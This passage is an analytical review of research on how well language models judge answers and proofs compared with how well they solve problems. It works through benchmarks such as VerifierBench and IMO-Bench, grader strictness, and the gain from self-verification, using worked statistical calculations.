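r(G,J | A) = [r(G,J) − r(G,A) × r(J,A)] / √[(1 − r(G,A)²)(1 − r(J,A)²)].

Lin and colleagues conclude that judging is largely independent of solving. For 11 judges on three datasets, 25 of the 33 partial correlations between the two abilities were below 0.3 and none was above 0.5. A partial correlation removes the effect of a third variable. For example, if the two abilities had an ordinary correlation of 0.45 with each other, and correlations of 0.5 and 0.6 with the third variable, their partial correlation would be only 0.22.

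That conclusion is too strong, because a small correlation between yes-or-no outcomes can correspond to a large difference in accuracy. Suppose a judge solves half the questions and gives the right verdict on 75% of them all. A simple correlation of 0.25 between solving a question and judging it correctly would then mean that its verdicts were right on about 86% of the questions it could solve and 64% of those it couldn't.

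The same researchers also had each judge compare the answer it was grading with its own. Unsurprisingly, this raised the average partial correlation by about 0.35, because the method makes the verdict depend on the judge's own answer. On MMLU-Pro, the method improved judging only for models that could answer more than half of the questions correctly.

### Writing well without understanding

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) argues that language models may learn to write good answers without the understanding a person would need, because they learn directly from expert text. The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and human workers on 13 language tasks in two forms, writing a response and choosing the right one from a list. On ten of the tasks, at least one model beat the humans at writing but did worse than them at choosing.

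Models made the most mistakes when the wrong options were only subtly wrong. On a summarising task, GPT-4 picked the right summary every time when the wrong ones were about something else, but only 19% of the time when they contained small errors. People were accurate in both cases. GPT-4 also wrote a story in which three friends spent years sketching designs for a house, then got a simple question about it wrong, answering that they had sketched only one design.

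However, the two forms of the test measure success differently. Any acceptable summary counts as a success in writing, but choosing requires picking the one summary that the researchers had marked as right. The results therefore don't show that GPT-4 was better at writing than at judging. They do support the claim that a person who wrote as well as GPT-4 would be better than GPT-4 at choosing. Both models are now very old.

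### Five models on the same olympiad problems

In IMO-Bench, Luong and colleagues tested five models on both writing and grading proofs for the same 30 problems, which allows a small comparison of the two abilities. The table gives the models' scores, with ranks in brackets.

| Model | Advanced proof score | Grading accuracy | Grading error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO Gold) | 65.7% (1) | 50.2% (3) | 18.4% (1) |
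| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 37.6% (2) | 52.5% (2) | 20.5% (3) |
| o3 | 20.5% (3) | 54.0% (1) | 20.2% (2) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.6% (4) | 44.3% (5) | 30.2% (5) |
| o4-mini | 11.4% (5) | 47.3% (4) | 25.2% (4) |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)].

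The squared rank differences between proof score and grading accuracy are 4, 0, 4, 1 and 1, which add up to 10, so ρ = 1 − 60/120 = 0.5. Between proof score and grading error, with lower error ranked higher, the squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

Five models are far too few to settle how judging ability relates to problem-solving ability. Of the 120 ways to rank them, 27 would give a correlation of at least 0.5 with any fixed ranking, so chance alone would produce one that high 22.5% of the time, and one of 0.8 or more about 7% of the time. Small differences in score can also change the result. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and o3 differ by only 0.3 points in grading error, and swapping them would raise the correlation of 0.8 to 0.9. Three of the five models are also versions of Gemini, so they are hardly independent examples.

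### VerifierBench and its error types

AdvancedMathBench (Kong and colleagues, July 2026) compares more models on harder mathematics. Its first part, ProverBench, contains 245 university and doctoral-level problems for models to prove, and its second, VerifierBench, contains 888 model-written proofs for models to judge without an answer key.

The researchers chose proofs that are hard to judge. They had Intern-S2-Preview, the model they also trained as a grader, judge each candidate proof several times, and they kept proofs on which its verdicts varied. Experts with PhD-level training then analysed each argument as a whole, because the first mistake in a proof may be harmless while a later one invalidates it. As in the training data, the experts separated fatal errors from recoverable ones.

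One of the proofs is meant to show that, of all smooth closed curves enclosing a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. One step uses the wrong sign convention, which is recoverable. The fatal error comes later, where the proof shows that only a circle meets the conditions for a minimum and concludes that the circle is the minimum, without proving that a minimum exists. The same reasoning would "prove" that 1 is the largest whole number, because any whole number n above 1 is smaller than n² and so can't be the largest, which leaves only 1.

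The table shows results for six of the 11 entries. A grader earns credit for reasons that match the experts' analysis, but it still gets half credit if it rejects a flawed proof for poor reasons.

| Model | Doctoral problems solved | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Score on flawed proofs, counting reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest reasoning) | 48.9% | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1 |
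| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.0% | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 40.0% | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 26.7% | 66.9% | 65.0% | 50.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.8% | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.2% | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0 |

Kong and colleagues summarise each grader's performance with a balanced F1 score, the harmonic mean of its scores on valid and flawed proofs, which is low if either score is low. When the graders' reasons were counted, DeepSeek-V4-Pro came first with 65.1, just ahead of GPT-5.5 with 64.9. Claude Opus 4.8 solved as many doctoral problems as DeepSeek but scored only 51.0, because it accepted most of the flawed proofs.

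The researchers also sorted the errors made by GPT-5.5 and Intern-S2-Preview, both when they wrote proofs and when they graded them.

| Kind of error | In GPT-5.5's own failed proofs | In flawed proofs GPT-5.5 accepted | In Intern's own failed proofs | In flawed proofs Intern accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong aim or misread problem | 44% | 10% | 27% | 14% |
| Unsupported assumption or misused theorem | 13% | 1% | 10% | 2% |
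| Faulty reasoning | 28% | 66% | 46% | 61% |
| Missing part or wrong cross-reference | 2% | 22% | 10% | 24% |
| Other | 14% | 1% | 7% | 0% |
| Number of proofs | 94 | 112 | 177 | 251 |

Unjustified leaps in reasoning were the most common errors that GPT-5.5 missed, appearing in 51 of the 112 flawed proofs it accepted. Kong and colleagues point out that GPT-5.5 rarely leaves its own proofs incomplete but often overlooks incompleteness in other proofs, and they infer that avoiding an error and detecting it are different abilities. These figures alone can't establish that, because a common kind of error will produce many misses even if a grader usually catches it.

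The two models also tended to make opposite errors. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, for example in requiring routine steps that mathematicians normally leave out. Intern rejected only 17 valid proofs but accepted more than twice as many flawed ones as GPT-5.5 did.

### How strictness produces the pattern

For a closer comparison, Kong and colleagues used 31 doctoral problems that appear in both parts of the benchmark, with 91 proofs to judge. The table shows the rank correlation between solving and judging for all 11 entries. Two of these are GPT-5.5 at different reasoning settings, and the last column leaves both out. That column and the whole bottom row are calculated from the published scores.

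| Judging score, counting reasons | All 11 entries | Without GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting valid proofs | −0.492 | −0.08 |
| Rejecting flawed proofs | 0.784 | 0.64 |
| Balanced F1 | 0.214 | 0.61 |
| Simple average of the two scores | −0.16 | 0.53 |

Better solvers were clearly better at rejecting flawed proofs. The correlation across 11 models was 0.784, and chance would produce one that strong less than 1% of the time if the two abilities were unrelated. The other published correlations could easily be due to chance, and they depend heavily on GPT-5.5, which was the best solver but accepted only about 53% of the valid proofs. Leaving out GPT-5.5 raises the correlation between solving ability and balanced F1 from 0.21 to 0.61, so the matched test is poor evidence that solving and judging are unrelated.

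Differences in strictness can produce this pattern even if every model is equally good at telling valid proofs from flawed ones. If a grader rejects any proof whose estimated chance of being flawed exceeds a threshold, lowering the threshold makes it reject more flawed proofs but also more valid ones. If better solvers tend to have lower thresholds, solving ability will correlate positively with rejecting flawed proofs and negatively with accepting valid ones. These two effects partly cancel in an overall score.

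A simple calculation shows how much strictness could explain. Suppose a grader's doubts follow a bell curve and average 1.4 standard deviations higher for flawed proofs than for valid ones. The table shows the effect of two limits, measured from the average doubt about a valid proof.

| Limit | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 (lenient) | 96% | 38% |
| 0.8 (strict) | 79% | 73% |

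On the full VerifierBench, GPT-OSS-120B's results nearly match the lenient grader's, and GPT-5.5's nearly match the strict grader's. On this measure, the two models separated valid proofs from flawed ones equally well, although GPT-5.5 solved 49% of the doctoral problems and GPT-OSS-120B only 2%. The same calculation gives a separation of between 1.2 and 1.5 for ten of the 11 entries, and 0.8 for GPT-5.2.

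So strictness explains most of the difference between these graders' verdicts. It may explain less on other proofs. The researchers selected proofs that a fairly weak model found hard to judge, which may have removed cases where a strong solver would have an advantage. The calculation also ignores the graders' reasons, so it doesn't separate graders that understood a proof from those that rejected it for the wrong reason.

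### Prompting, labels and practice

The prompt can change how strictly a model grades. The VerifierBench prompt includes an instruction to judge conservatively when a step lacks justification, and GPT-5.5 may have followed it more closely than the other models did. Naik and colleagues' comparison of prompts showed how much such wording can matter. A comparison of models with a single prompt therefore partly measures how well that prompt suits each model.

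The labels also affect the results. VerifierBench counts a proof as fully correct only if it has no errors, even recoverable ones. In 11 of the 112 flawed proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted, the missed error was a wrong reference to an earlier step or lemma. A mathematician might reasonably accept such a proof. The experts could also see models' assessments while they worked, and although they were told not to trust these by default, the assessments may have influenced some labels.

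Experts may also have missed real errors in proofs they marked valid, as Huang and colleagues found on another benchmark. This would lower strong graders' scores most. But in the matched test, GPT-5.5 rejected about 47% of the proofs marked valid. Even if half of those rejections were right, it would still have wrongly rejected almost a quarter of these proofs.

The best evidence that judging is partly a separate skill comes from training. When Kong and colleagues trained Intern-S2-Preview to grade, it accepted more valid proofs and rejected more flawed ones. A change in strictness would have improved one figure and worsened the other. The model was rewarded for judging, so it improved through practice at that task. It may have partly learned to use a reference solution, because the researchers' grading system can show one to the grader.

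This is compatible with Krumdick and colleagues' results. A model needs some of the same knowledge to judge an answer as to produce it, but judging also requires looking for faults and deciding how serious they are, neither of which a problem-solving score measures.

### What a judging score adds

A model's score on a set of problems shows how often it is wrong, but not whether it can recognise its mistakes. The judges that Krumdick and colleagues tested accepted their own wrong responses more often than those of other models. The difference was especially large when the judge had no reference answer or used its own answer as the reference, and smaller when an expert had written the reference.

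Judging ability determines how much a model gains from making several attempts. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then 16 attempts will include at least one correct solution 1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 81% of the time. Having a perfect judge choose among the 16 would raise the model's success rate from 10% to 81%, while choosing at random would leave it at 10%. Two models with the same single-attempt score could therefore have very different success rates when they make several attempts and judge their own answers.

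Judging matters most where people can't easily check the work themselves. Saunders and colleagues found that people noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries when they had a model's criticisms to help them. The criticisms also helped them catch errors that other people had planted to mislead them. But people can check a summary in about ten minutes, so this result doesn't show how much criticisms would help with a long proof. A misleading criticism of a good answer can also look as convincing as a fair criticism of a bad one.

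### When a model learns from its own verdicts

If a model can recognise its better answers, it can train on them and improve without outside help. Suppose it answers correctly with probability p, and as a judge it accepts a share a of its correct answers and a share b of its wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are correct is

pa / [pa + (1 − p)b].

Suppose 30% of a model's answers are correct, and when it judges them it accepts 90% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Then 49% of the accepted answers are correct, which makes them much better training material than the full set. If it also accepts 90% of the wrong answers, only 30% of the accepted answers are correct, and the model gains nothing by training on them instead of the full set. The difference in accuracy between the answers a model accepts and all its answers is one form of the generation–verification gap.

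*Mind the Gap* (2024) measured this gap for models of different sizes on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The table shows the relative gap in percent for Alibaba's Qwen-1.5 models. The models judged their own answers either by multiple choice or by reasoning first and then giving a verdict or a score.

| Model size | Multiple choice | Verdict after reasoning | Score after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
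| 0.5 billion | −1.62 | −0.07 | −0.01 |
| 1.8 billion | 2.36 | 1.04 | 0.95 |
| 7 billion | 7.46 | 3.98 | 1.84 |
| 14 billion | −6.09 | 1.79 | 1.69 |
| 72 billion | 4.61 | 3.43 | 2.47 |

The smallest model gained nothing from judging its own answers. Most of the larger ones gained a little, but the gain did not grow steadily with size. The 14-billion-parameter model chose worse answers when it judged by multiple choice but better ones when it reasoned first, so whether self-judging helped depended on how the model was asked to judge. Combining methods sometimes worked better than using either alone. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model, the gain was 5.04 with multiple choice, 2.78 with scoring and 7.68 with both.

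A model that judges answers better than it produces them may lose that advantage as training continues. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are correct, 35% have errors it always notices and 35% have errors it never notices. After it discards the errors it notices, 30/65 ≈ 46% of the remaining answers are correct. If training taught the model to produce only answers like these, it would accept all of them in the next round of judging, and its accuracy would stop improving at 46%.

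Zhou's experiment with simple maths is a more extreme case. The grader accepted more and more answers, but the share that was correct did not rise. *The Future of Facts* (2026) later examined the gap for factual knowledge, and it cites work by Saad-Falcon and colleagues on narrowing the gap by using more computation for verification.

Extra computation also helped DeepSeekMath-V2 keep improving, because training its grader on the results of repeated readings could teach it to find errors in one reading that had previously taken many. This works only while repeated readings find errors that a single reading misses. If the grader misses a mistake every time, the correction has to come from outside the model, such as from an expert or a formal proof checker.
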